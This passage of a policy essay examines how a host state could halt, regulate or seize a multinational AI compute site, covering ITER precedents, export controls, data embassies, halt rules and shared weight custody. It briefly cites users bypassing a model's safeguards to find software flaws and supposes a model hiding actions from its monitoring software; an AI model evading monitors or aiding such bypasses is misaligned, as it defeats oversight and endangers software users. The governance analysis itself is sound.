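The proposal closest to ITER in form is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose one highly secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would ban training runs above a set size everywhere else, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ operations. The paper cites ITER as a precedent for controlling a technology by concentrating its equipment in one place.

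Hausenloy and colleagues want the facility in a neutral and secure location such as Singapore, which has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both the United States and China. Neutrality would reassure members who fear that the host will favour a rival, but a neutral host still has planning and energy laws. Singapore itself allowed almost no new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because of the land and electricity they needed, then selected a few operators through a competition. The paper also considers a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would leave each host with power over only part of the project.

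People use the slogan "CERN for AI" for different plans. An organisation closely modelled on CERN would have immunity under a treaty and negotiate its safety rules with its host states. The European projects that have been compared to CERN resemble it much less closely. RAISE, which the European Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025, is a virtual institute with no single site to regulate. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen also invoked CERN in February 2025 when she announced AI gigafactories, data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

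The gigafactories come under EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing partnership, which already runs something like a multinational compute site. EuroHPC and eleven countries jointly bought LUMI, a supercomputer at Kajaani in Finland. EuroHPC owns the machine, and CSC, a Finnish company owned by the state and the universities, houses and operates it under a hosting agreement. Disputes about such an agreement go to the EU's Court of Justice, and an EU protocol protects EuroHPC's property from seizure by national authorities. But EuroHPC does not own the building, and Finnish law on construction, electricity and safety applies there as it does to other buildings.

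In January 2026 the EU's governments amended EuroHPC's regulation so that EuroHPC could also support gigafactories. The EU budget may cover up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment. Companies and national governments would pay for most of the rest, so a gigafactory would probably be less protected against its host state than LUMI is.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, prefers a different precedent: Intelsat, the satellite network that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 (*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025). The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the American share, so at least some European states had to agree.

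Intelsat's most valuable equipment was in orbit, where it had no host state, an advantage no data centre can have. Intelsat still needed other countries to build receiving stations or let Americans build them, so some negotiation was unavoidable, as Forethought notes.

A later paper, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), turns the precedent into a detailed plan. Nine founding members would own the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other eight would share 15%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds, which the founders' combined 67% would just meet without anyone else's votes. The main text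 also requires six of the nine founders to agree to a major decision, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits this requirement.

Under Forethought's proposal, half of the computing capacity would be in the United States. Forethought acknowledges the risk that the United States might seize the data centres once it had AGI, and proposes two technical defences. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If it proves feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and two-thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to decrypt them.

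The draft treaty has no clause on immunity, permits or inspections, so by default each data centre would come under the ordinary law of the country where it stands. Forethought published the plan as work in progress, from a line of research its author did not intend to continue. No government appears to have taken up either this plan or MAGIC.

### Land, water and electricity

A host state's most familiar power is to refuse planning permission, or to take so long over it that the developer leaves. Apple announced a data centre at Athenry, in the west of Ireland, in February 2015. The planning board approved it in August 2016, but objectors went to court. Although the Irish government had not wanted to stop the project, Apple gave it up in May 2018 and blamed the delay.

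Courts can reverse environmental permits after they are granted. In February 2024 an environmental court in Santiago partly reversed the permit for a Google data centre and required a new assessment of the effects of climate change on the area's water. Google later said it would start again with a design that used less water.

The company that owns the site may also start operating equipment without waiting for a permit. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI began running gas turbines to power its Colossus cluster in 2024 but received a county air permit, for 15 turbines, only in July 2025. Under a hold point like ITER's, xAI would have needed the regulator's agreement before starting the first turbine.

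None of these authorities had any say over what the computers would be used for. A planning officer may ask about a data centre's water use and fan noise, but has no legal reason to ask which model it will train.

Electricity gives the host a stronger hold. If each chip in a gigafactory draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 100,000 chips need

100,000 × 1.5 kW = 150 MW

which is as much as a small city uses. In Ireland, where data centres consumed 22% of metered electricity in 2024, the energy regulator tightened the rules for new connections in November 2021. The grid operator then in effect stopped offering them around Dublin until 2028. In December 2025 the regulator reopened the way for data centres that bring their own generation or storage. A project that wants to avoid dependence on the host's grid can do the same, although it then needs permits for a power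 station and probably a gas pipeline.

A grid operator can also cut power to a site that is already running. A 2025 Texas law requires very large users that connect from 2026 onwards to accept disconnection when the grid is short of power. The law is meant for emergencies, and a government that used it against one unwelcome customer when there was no shortage would have trouble in court. But the disconnection would still interrupt training, and the site's operator could contest it only afterwards.

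If an international organisation owned the data centre, its immunity might limit many of these powers. ITER's members dealt with that problem for nuclear safety by listing the fields in which their organisation must follow French law. A treaty for an AI site would need its own list, and the host would presumably want it to include electricity and planning.

### National-security orders

Security law lets a government act against a particular owner for reasons it need not fully disclose. In May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne, a company with Chinese owners, to sell land within a mile of a Wyoming air force base that houses nuclear missiles. MineOne had filled the site with specialised computers for mining cryptocurrency. The order gave it 120 days to sell and required it to remove equipment. The government objected to who owned the computers and where they stood, although they posed no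 ordinary safety risk.

The Dutch government went further in September 2025. It used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to give a minister the power to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker with its headquarters in Nijmegen. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers ran short of parts, and the minister suspended the order in November. Nexperia is not a data centre, but the case shows that a host's powers can go beyond refusing permission. A power to reverse decisions comes much closer to directing a company than anything ASNR can do at ITER. The Dutch government also found that it could not use the power for long without hurting European industry.

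### Does any state license AI as France licenses ITER?

In AI, hold points like ITER's would fit naturally at the start of a large training run and at the release of the finished model. As of December 2026, the three largest AI jurisdictions compare as follows.

| Jurisdiction | Before training | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | No approval | Security assessment and registration for services offered to the public | Authorities can order changes or suspension |
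| European Union | No approval, but the developer must notify the Commission of very large models | No approval | The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| United States | No approval | Government access up to 30 days early, voluntary in form | Export controls, by private letter |

China comes closest to having a hold point. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies to assess the security of generative AI services and register them before offering them to the public. In practice, officials test a service and decide when it can launch. Baidu released its chatbot Ernie to the general public on 31 August 2023, after receiving approval. The rules cover services for the Chinese public, so a laboratory that trains a model and keeps it for its own use does not need this approval.

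The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations of training computation, or of learning that it will reach them. The notification does not stop the training, and the Act does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models with fines, but these powers apply to models on the market, not to the buildings where they were trained. Spanish authorities would therefore regulate the electricity use of a gigafactory in Spain, while the Commission would regulate its models.

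A regulator can force an AI service to withdraw from a country without any law on AI. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks, while OpenAI's computers continued to serve users elsewhere.

No state appears to require permission to start a training run. That stage would matter most for a shared site, because the finished model might never be sold.

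### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

No government has come closer to stopping a frontier AI project than the United States did in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to see new models before release. The order included a disclaimer that it did not authorise a mandatory licence. Just Security (2026) argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute to base it on.

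Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The company had tested it with the government beforehand and received approval to deploy it, according to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Three days after the release, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access Fable or Mythos 5, a more restricted model with strong hacking abilities. Officials believed users could get around Fable's safeguards and use it to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

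The letter did not order Anthropic to switch anything off, but the company disabled both models for everyone because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreigners. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

The letter relied on the Commerce Department's long-standing power to inform a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department usually uses this power to stop sales of chips or machine tools to named customers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two weak points in the letter's legal basis. The department had never before treated a model itself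 as a controlled technology. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

The department lifted the controls without waiting for a court. In a second letter, on 26 June, it exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a third letter, dated 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

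The letter differs from ASN's refusal at ITER in almost every procedural respect. ASN gave technical reasons for refusing a step that ITER had not yet taken. Commerce interrupted a service that was already in use, three days after its release, and the public learned of the letter from the company and the press. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). An operator that has passed a hold point at ITER can be fairly confident of keeping its permission, whereas Anthropic's prior approval lasted less than a week.

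On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got clearance for a general release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. A contributor to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of American politics, agreed. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's procedure.

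The United States has something that works like a hold point before a model's release, but it lacks the features that make ITER's hold points predictable. The government finished the framework in August but has not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists several unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing a model with other governments. In a multinational project, such a restriction could keep members from seeing what they had paid for.

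The nationality rule is the worst part of the precedent for a multinational project. Suppose a consortium like the one Forethought describes trained a model at an American site and received the same letter. Its British, Japanese and German staff would lose access, as would their governments, while the American staff could carry on. Anthropic shut down because it could not separate its users by nationality, but a high-security laboratory would have a record of the nationality of everyone who enters, so the host could exclude its partners without stopping the work.

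This is only a possibility, because the letter's legal basis was uncertain and it lasted 18 days. A treaty could also exempt the members' staff, as the June exemption did for Anthropic's staff. If it did not, an ordinary export rule would give an American host a power that France has never had over ITER's foreign scientists.

### Chips and the state that supplies them

A project can choose its host from dozens of countries, but nearly all the most capable AI chips are American designs. The United States can therefore set conditions for data centres in other countries.

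The United States has for some time controlled who can own advanced chips. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send them to a company headquartered in China, even if the company takes delivery elsewhere (Greenberg Traurig, 2026). That left a gap, because a Chinese company could still rent time on chips that someone else owned. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling that kind of access, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026).

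A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes the gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies from China or any other country under an American arms embargo. A company is treated as being from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The licence requirement applies to data centres worldwide, although Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes a rule about data centres located in embargoed countries.

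The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a common chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

In a data centre with 100,000 of these chips, a Chinese company would exceed the limit by using less than 1% of them. With newer, faster chips, a few hundred would be enough. The limit also applies to the total across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the customer's computing between several sites.

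The rule still applies after the chips are delivered. If an operator installs them for European customers and later opens them to a Chinese company above the threshold, that change of use can need a licence. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain one, until about 17 February 2027, or they "face future export restrictions". This threat works much like a hold point. American officials cannot enter a data centre in Malaysia and switch it off, but they can restrict exports of the new chips its operator will want in a year or two.

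China and Russia are both ITER members and both on the embargo list. If a company from either country did a share of the work at a compute site with the same membership, the whole site could need American permission. The rule refers to companies, so a Chinese ministry or university might fall outside it, although older American controls would probably apply to them.

The rule also adds Singapore to a list of five countries, with Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, where shipments of advanced chips need a US licence because the chips might be diverted. The requirement covers all customers, though buyers headquartered in the United States are largely exempt. A consortium that followed the MAGIC proposal and chose Singapore for its neutrality would therefore need a US licence for its chips, while an American cloud company there would mostly only have to report its purchases.

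The United States can also attach conditions when it approves chip exports. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule for some advanced chips that requires the buyer to screen its customers and the applicant to list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The Emirates had announced a very large AI campus with President Trump that May and had the land, money and electricity for it, but still had to wait six months for permission to buy chips for the first part.

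Before the chips arrive, the supplier has more power than the host, because the project could find another host more easily than another source of chips. The supplier's power is also easier to enforce, because the penalties fall on exporters such as Nvidia, which have no immunity, so the project's legal status hardly matters. After installation, the host has the advantage, since it can cut off the electricity immediately, while the supplier can only refuse the next delivery. The supplier's power then returns gradually as the chips age and rivals buy better ones.

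A treaty could limit this power if the United States joined. In Forethought's plan, the benefits of membership include the right to buy advanced chips. But the United States would then host half the capacity, hold a majority of the votes and be the chief supplier, a combination of roles that no party at ITER has.

### Data embassies

Some governments already keep computers abroad on terms that deny the host state access to them. In June 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement on what both call a data embassy. Estonia keeps backup copies of essential state records, such as its land and population registers, on its own servers in a government data centre in Luxembourg. If an invasion or a cyberattack disabled Estonia's domestic systems, its government could keep running from the copies.

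Estonia's servers in Luxembourg are called a "data embassy", but they are not part of a diplomatic mission. The law on embassies does not clearly protect them, so the two countries wrote the protection into their own agreement. The server rooms are inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter them without Estonia's permission, except in an emergency such as a fire. They also may not search or seize the equipment or the data. Monaco later made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg.

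This model would give an AI site more protection than ITER has. ITER's premises are also inviolable, but its members agreed to obey French nuclear law and to let French inspectors in. Estonia accepted nothing comparable, presumably because backup servers don't endanger the people of Luxembourg. A host might worry more about a laboratory training the most capable AI model in the world. It would probably ask for inspections, which would bring the agreement closer to ITER's.

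A host state would also have more leverage over a large compute site than Luxembourg has over Estonia's servers. Those servers need little electricity, and if Luxembourg cut them off, Estonia would still have the original data. A compute site with 100,000 chips depends on its host for 150 megawatts and has no duplicate. Inviolability would keep the police away from the model weights, but the host could still cut the power at the substation, which is outside the site.

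Saudi Arabia has tried to adapt the idea to AI. A draft law that its communications regulator published in April 2025 would create several kinds of data centre governed by foreign law. In the most protected kind, a foreign government would have a site for its own use, with privileges and immunities set by a treaty between the two states. The draft is designed for one guest government at a time. If a site had several owners, the treaty would also have to settle whose law applied inside the building and who could consent to entry.

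## Whether stopping power would give a host control of an AI site

A host can use permits to control a shared facility if it can lawfully halt the work, the project cannot leave, the legal tests leave room for aims other than safety, and ministers can steer the regulator. ITER does not meet these conditions, mainly because French ministers cannot promise or withhold ASNR's agreement. An AI compute project could relocate more easily than a reactor. But its host would find it easier to justify a halt, and the minister who wanted a concession might also be the one who ordered the halt.

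### Halting a project without an agreed standard

ITER's licence contained a limit, so ASN could tell ITER in 2022 that it was planning too much neutron exposure. Other dangerous industries set numerical limits on the risk itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

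AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability at which a company promises to add safeguards or stop. Each company writes its own. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared what three leading companies had published on cyberattacks. A model could reach OpenAI's "High" level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold, and Anthropic had dropped the category that February. For biological weapons, there was too little evidence to support any common number.

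Anterola and colleagues would rather measure expected harm. For one type of attack, this is

E = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. Suppose experts expect 1,000 attempts, put the chance of success between 1% and 10%, and put the harm between 1 and 10 million euros. The expected harm is then anywhere from 10 million to 1 billion euros a year. If the legal limit were 100 million, a regulator could defend either answer.

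A state that wanted to license AI as France licenses ITER would also ask for a safety case. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Engineers are supposed to start the case during design and keep it up to date until the system is retired. Safety cases for AI are mostly based on tests of a finished model. Feakins and colleagues object that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they passed tests.

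A good safety case for a very advanced model may also not be possible. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) would require developers to prove that the risk is below a limit set by the project's board, but accepts that a watertight case may be impossible before the model has been trained. A regulator could therefore refuse every large training run by applying that standard strictly, or be more lenient and accept a partial case. A court would have trouble annulling either decision, even if the real reason for a refusal was a trade dispute.

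ASNR has discretion too, since nobody has built a machine like ITER before. But outside engineers can check its objections, which concern a weld, a slab or a radiation dose.

### When the minister signs the order

The US government's halt of Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows what can happen without a standard. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the Commerce Department's order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic reports that researchers at the department's own testing centre considered both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. ASNR has to publish its experts' assessments, whereas the US government had not published even the order when Just Security analysed it.

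Outsiders therefore could not establish the motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and noted that the administration was already in conflict with the company, so it was hard to tell whether the decision was a safety measure or an attack on a firm the administration disliked. Transformer still agreed with Anthropic that governments should be able to block unsafe models.

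The order may not have been lawful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that a Biden administration rule would have added a category for model weights to the export rules, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The legal doubt made little practical difference, because the government lifted the controls after 18 days, before any court had ruled. An unlawful halt can still work if the target gives in before a court rules.

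Anthropic did make concessions after the halt. It had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, but it later promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing, and computing capacity for government research. The halt may not be the only reason, since Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and, as Bove notes, was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Still, providing computing capacity for government research goes well beyond repairing one safeguard, and ASNR's commissioners could hardly ask ITER for anything similar.

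In the American case, the Commerce Secretary signed the letter himself, so the same government could make a demand and lift the order. That does not hold at ITER, and it would hold less firmly for a site in the European Union than in the American case. A Spanish minister who wanted a favour from a gigafactory would have no authority over its models and would have to work through planning or electricity officials, who may be legally independent.

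### Copying the model and moving the work

Moving a model takes far less effort than moving a reactor. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, and the site has a connection of 5 gigabits per second:

8 × 10¹² bits / (5 × 10⁹ bits per second) = 1,600 seconds

Copying would take about 27 minutes. A checkpoint, the saved state used to resume training, may be several times larger, but engineers could still move it within hours.

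The copy is of little use without enough chips. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) estimates that Europe had operating capacity equal to about 123,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the beginning of 2026, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States. A site with 100,000 H100s would have held four-fifths of Europe's capacity, so a European project that had to leave it would have found few other chips in Europe. If companies build everything they plan, Europe will have capacity equal to about 3.2 million H100s by 2030, and a site of the same size would hold 3% of it. Most of those chips will have other users, but a project with money could probably rent some.

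A developer need not find all the chips for a training run in one place. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a method that divides training between groups of chips that exchange updates only occasionally. Google used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In tests with artificial failures, training continued when whole groups dropped out, and those groups later rejoined. That model is small, but Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a 10-gigawatt training run could be spread over 23 sites along a 4,800-kilometre fibre network.

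Training a leading model still requires large data centres with dedicated connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* found that the biggest models trained over the ordinary internet used about a thousandth of the computation of leading models. A project that left one host could therefore move only to another with a large data centre.

The host may also forbid members from copying the weights abroad. According to Mayer Brown, the June order required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or re-exporting its two models or transferring them within a foreign country, and this covered foreign persons anywhere. A host with a similar power could keep the weights in the country while it negotiated. Good security would have much the same effect, because measures that prevent a spy from sending out the weights also prevent a member from doing so quickly.

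Members could keep using a trained model during a halt if they distributed copies before any dispute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a joint training project for American allies, includes an option to transfer the finished weights to a licensed company or agency in each member state. Those members might still have nowhere to train the model's successor.

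The host of an AI site also depends less on the project than France does on ITER. France has no other use for a tokamak building, but if the host of an AI site could get control of 100,000 idle chips, it could find other customers for them while chips are scarce.

However, the members will soon need another site. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the largest site would have eight times the computing capacity after 21 months. A host that abused its position could lose the next site to a neighbour. ITER's members cannot threaten to take their next reactor away from France, because they are not about to build a second one.

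### What a delay is worth, and what a seizure is worth

A 12-month refusal would take up about 3% of ITER's 35-year treaty. AI developers can do a great deal in a quarter of that time. Microsoft's data centre near Atlanta could complete 23 training runs as large as GPT-4's every month, according to Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. In a 90-day halt, a rival with that site could do about 70. If the record for data centre size also kept doubling every seven months, the largest rival site would grow by about a third:

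2^(3/7) ≈ 1.35

Idle equipment is expensive as well. Suppose a 100,000-chip site cost 5 billion euros and loses its value evenly over four years. A 90-day halt then wastes

5 billion × 90 / 1,460 ≈ 308 million euros

or roughly 100 million a month. With the 20 million a month assumed earlier for ITER, it would take more than 15 months to do as much damage. A host could therefore put heavy pressure on an AI project with a short halt that looks like a sensible precaution.

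How much pressure a halt puts on the members depends on competition. If they had a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI, as the MAGIC proposal intends, nobody would overtake them during the halt and they would lose only the use of their chips. They would then have less reason to give in to the host or to object to a cautious regulator.

A host might want to take over the site, not just win a concession. If France took over ITER today, it would have an unfinished reactor that still needed parts and expertise from the other members. A host that took over a running AI site might have a finished model and enough chips to use it the same day. It would need people to operate the system, but some of the staff would probably be its own citizens.

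How the host carries out a halt therefore matters a great deal. Nobody can use the model there if the host cuts the electricity, but if it sends foreign staff home and leaves the machines running, only the host can use equipment that several countries paid for. The members might not be able to tell from outside whether the host was investigating the model or using it.

### A 90-day halt at a site owned by five states

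In a hypothetical case, five states each own a fifth of a 100,000-chip site. One hosts it. The others are a state that controls the export of advanced chips, the home state of the company that develops the model, a state with a second data centre of 20,000 similar chips, and a state that contributed only money. Under their treaty, which resembles ITER's, the organisation has legal immunity but must obey the host's law on AI safety. Disputes go to mediation, then to arbitration if both sides agree.

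Suppose the host's technology minister orders a 90-day halt halfway through a 120-day training run, after a test suggests that the model hides some of its actions from the software that monitors it. The test result is genuine, but the minister has also been asking for the host's companies to get the model six months before anyone else.

The chip exporter can threaten to refuse future deliveries. This is a serious threat if the site is due for new chips next year, but refusing them would not restart the current run and would hurt the other three members as much as the host.

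The company's home state can tell the developers to stop helping. That would make it harder for the host to use the model alone. It would also help keep the training run stopped, as the host has ordered.

The state with a second data centre can offer to finish the run there, if the members have a recent checkpoint. The remaining 60 days of work on 100,000 chips would take

60 × 100,000 / 20,000 = 300 days

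Waiting out the 90-day halt and then finishing at the original site, which would take another 60 days, adds up to 150 days. Even if engineers could restart immediately at the second site, it would need more than 40,000 chips to finish sooner. The offer is therefore not a practical way around the halt, although it would become one if the halt seemed likely to last a year.

The state that contributed money can withhold its next payment, which would probably breach the treaty, or start mediation. On ITER's timetable, mediation can take ninety days, the full length of the halt, and the host could then refuse arbitration.

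All four can also act together. They have most of the votes and can promise to build the next site elsewhere. They can instruct the organisation's director to keep training, but the host can disconnect the electricity outside the gate. Their most useful demand in the first week would be that their own experts repeat the test. If the result is serious, they need to know as much as the host does. If the minister refuses to show them the evidence, they have good reason to suspect a pretext.

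The halt costs each of the five members about 62 million euros in wasted equipment, and they may lose their lead over rivals. To end it, the other four might well give the host's companies a month or two of early access. The minister would then have used a safety power to gain a commercial advantage, but changing what the model was trained to do would still require the other members' votes. If the minister also wanted to change the training, seizing the site would be more effective than prolonging the halt.

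### Terms that would limit the host

A treaty for such a site has to prevent the host from abusing its power without creating a site that nobody can stop. Many obvious remedies for one problem make the other worse.

The members could begin with a clause like ITER's Article 14, which requires the organisation to obey the host's laws in listed fields. The members' list might include construction, electricity, worker safety and AI safety, and exclude trade policy and the nationality of staff. The clause could also cover laws the host passes later, as Article 14 does, because in two years a regulator may need tests that do not exist yet. But the members should require written reasons, access to the evidence and a maximum length for any halt, and should forbid the host from using the machines during it. The host could also have to pay for lost time if it halted the site without good cause, but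 compensation must not be automatic, because the regulator would then hesitate in a real emergency.

Another possibility is a regulator that all five states run together. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that partners in a treaty can build shared certification bodies that no single country could create. Such a body could test a model on everyone's behalf, but its voting rule would matter enormously. Suppose each state's inspectors, judging independently, would order a needless halt in 10% of safe cases and miss 30% of real dangers:

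| Who can halt the site | Needless halts | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| The host alone | 10% | 30% |
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.2% |
| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 16% |
| Only all five together | 0.001% | 83% |

A majority vote does better than the host deciding alone on both counts, while a unanimity rule would make the site almost impossible to stop. The real advantage of a majority would be smaller, because the inspectors would see the same tests and all five governments would lose money from a halt. The advantage would disappear if all five inspectors made the same mistakes.

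The treaty could combine two of these rules by letting any one state halt the site for a week and requiring three states to agree to extend the halt. A week's halt would waste about 24 million euros of equipment, which limits what a dishonest host could demand. The treaty would have to prevent a state from ordering another halt on the same evidence.

Arbitration would need a similar timetable. A standing panel with technical experts could hear both sides within days, while the halt remained in force. The arbitrators would also need a standard to apply. Members could agree in advance on common minimum thresholds and a shared way to measure them, as Anterola and colleagues propose. Their method yields a usable threshold for models that automate AI research, based on whether progress is accelerating beyond its earlier trend. Where the evidence is as thin as it is for biological weapons, arbitrators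 could check only whether the host had followed the procedure and acted in good faith.

### Spreading the chips and the keys

Using several sites would reduce any one host's control. If each of the five states had 20,000 chips, a halt in one country would remove a fifth of the capacity, and training could continue in the others. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele also see practical benefits, since electricity companies more readily supply several medium-sized sites than one very large one, and more countries share the advantages of hosting.

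But each site in this kind of training holds a complete copy of the model during the run, so five hosts could seize it instead of one. Spreading the work also makes a halt ordered in good faith less effective, because training would continue in the other four countries. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that a fully peer-to-peer network might leave no obvious point of intervention. Five large data centres are much easier to find than the nodes of such a network, but the treaty would have to oblige every host to carry out a joint order to stop.

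Shared custody of the encrypted weights, which Forethought suggests, addresses seizure more directly. One way to arrange it is to divide the key. Let the key be the number s in

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

where a and b are secret random numbers. Each of the five states receives one point on this curve. Any three points determine the curve and reveal s, but two are compatible with every possible value of s. Practical systems do this arithmetic with whole numbers in a finite range, so that partial information really reveals nothing. The host and one ally could not open the model, while three other members could do so without the host.

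Three states could also refuse to unlock the weights, so shared custody creates another power to stop the site. Shared custody protects stored weights much better than weights in use. Chips have to process the weights to train or run the model, so a host that seized a running site might recover them from memory unless the hardware kept them encrypted.

The kill switches in Forethought's international plan are also a defence against seizure. If any founder could use a switch alone, any founder could block the project, but if the founders had to agree first, they might act too late. The most useful switch would disable the machines temporarily when the host locks the other members out, and allow the machines to be restarted once those members return.

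### A host's veto as a safeguard

The members might still be wise to leave one state with independent power to stop the project. ASN refused ITER's application although none of the seven members had asked it to, and all of them wanted the reactor built. Members of an AI project could all want to continue for the same reasons, such as money already spent, fear of a rival or confidence in their own control. A joint regulator that answers to them might share those reasons.

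A multinational project may also have fewer outside checks than a company. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a government can monitor an AI company and take control if it becomes too powerful. A government project has no authority above it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips. Such threats have less effect on a coalition, because its members are stronger together. Countries outside the coalition could then have little influence over the group with the most powerful AI in the world.

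The coalition's internal votes might not solve this. Forethought's draft treaty does not list starting or pausing a training run as a major decision, so the United States could do either alone, within a general safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. A regulator in Canada or Japan with authority over the local data centre could at least halt the part of the training done there, and would have to explain why in public.

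The case for letting the host stop the site is weaker than at ITER. France regulates the reactor because an accident would harm people in France and because France must eventually take over the radioactive remains. A dangerous model could harm people anywhere, and people living near the data centre face no special risk. The host's claim rests mainly on its ability to switch off the electricity. Other countries have as much reason to want a say, which is an argument for having a joint body decide on any long halt.

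The safeguard could also strengthen the wrong state. If the United States hosted half the computing capacity, held most of the votes and controlled the supply of chips, giving it the power to stop the site as well would increase the concentration of power that the safeguard was meant to prevent. The power would do more good if it belonged to a smaller member whose regulator took no orders from ministers and whose government could not use the machines while they were stopped. The regulator would also have to use it before the project distributed the weights, because closing one data centre would not stop a model already running in four others.
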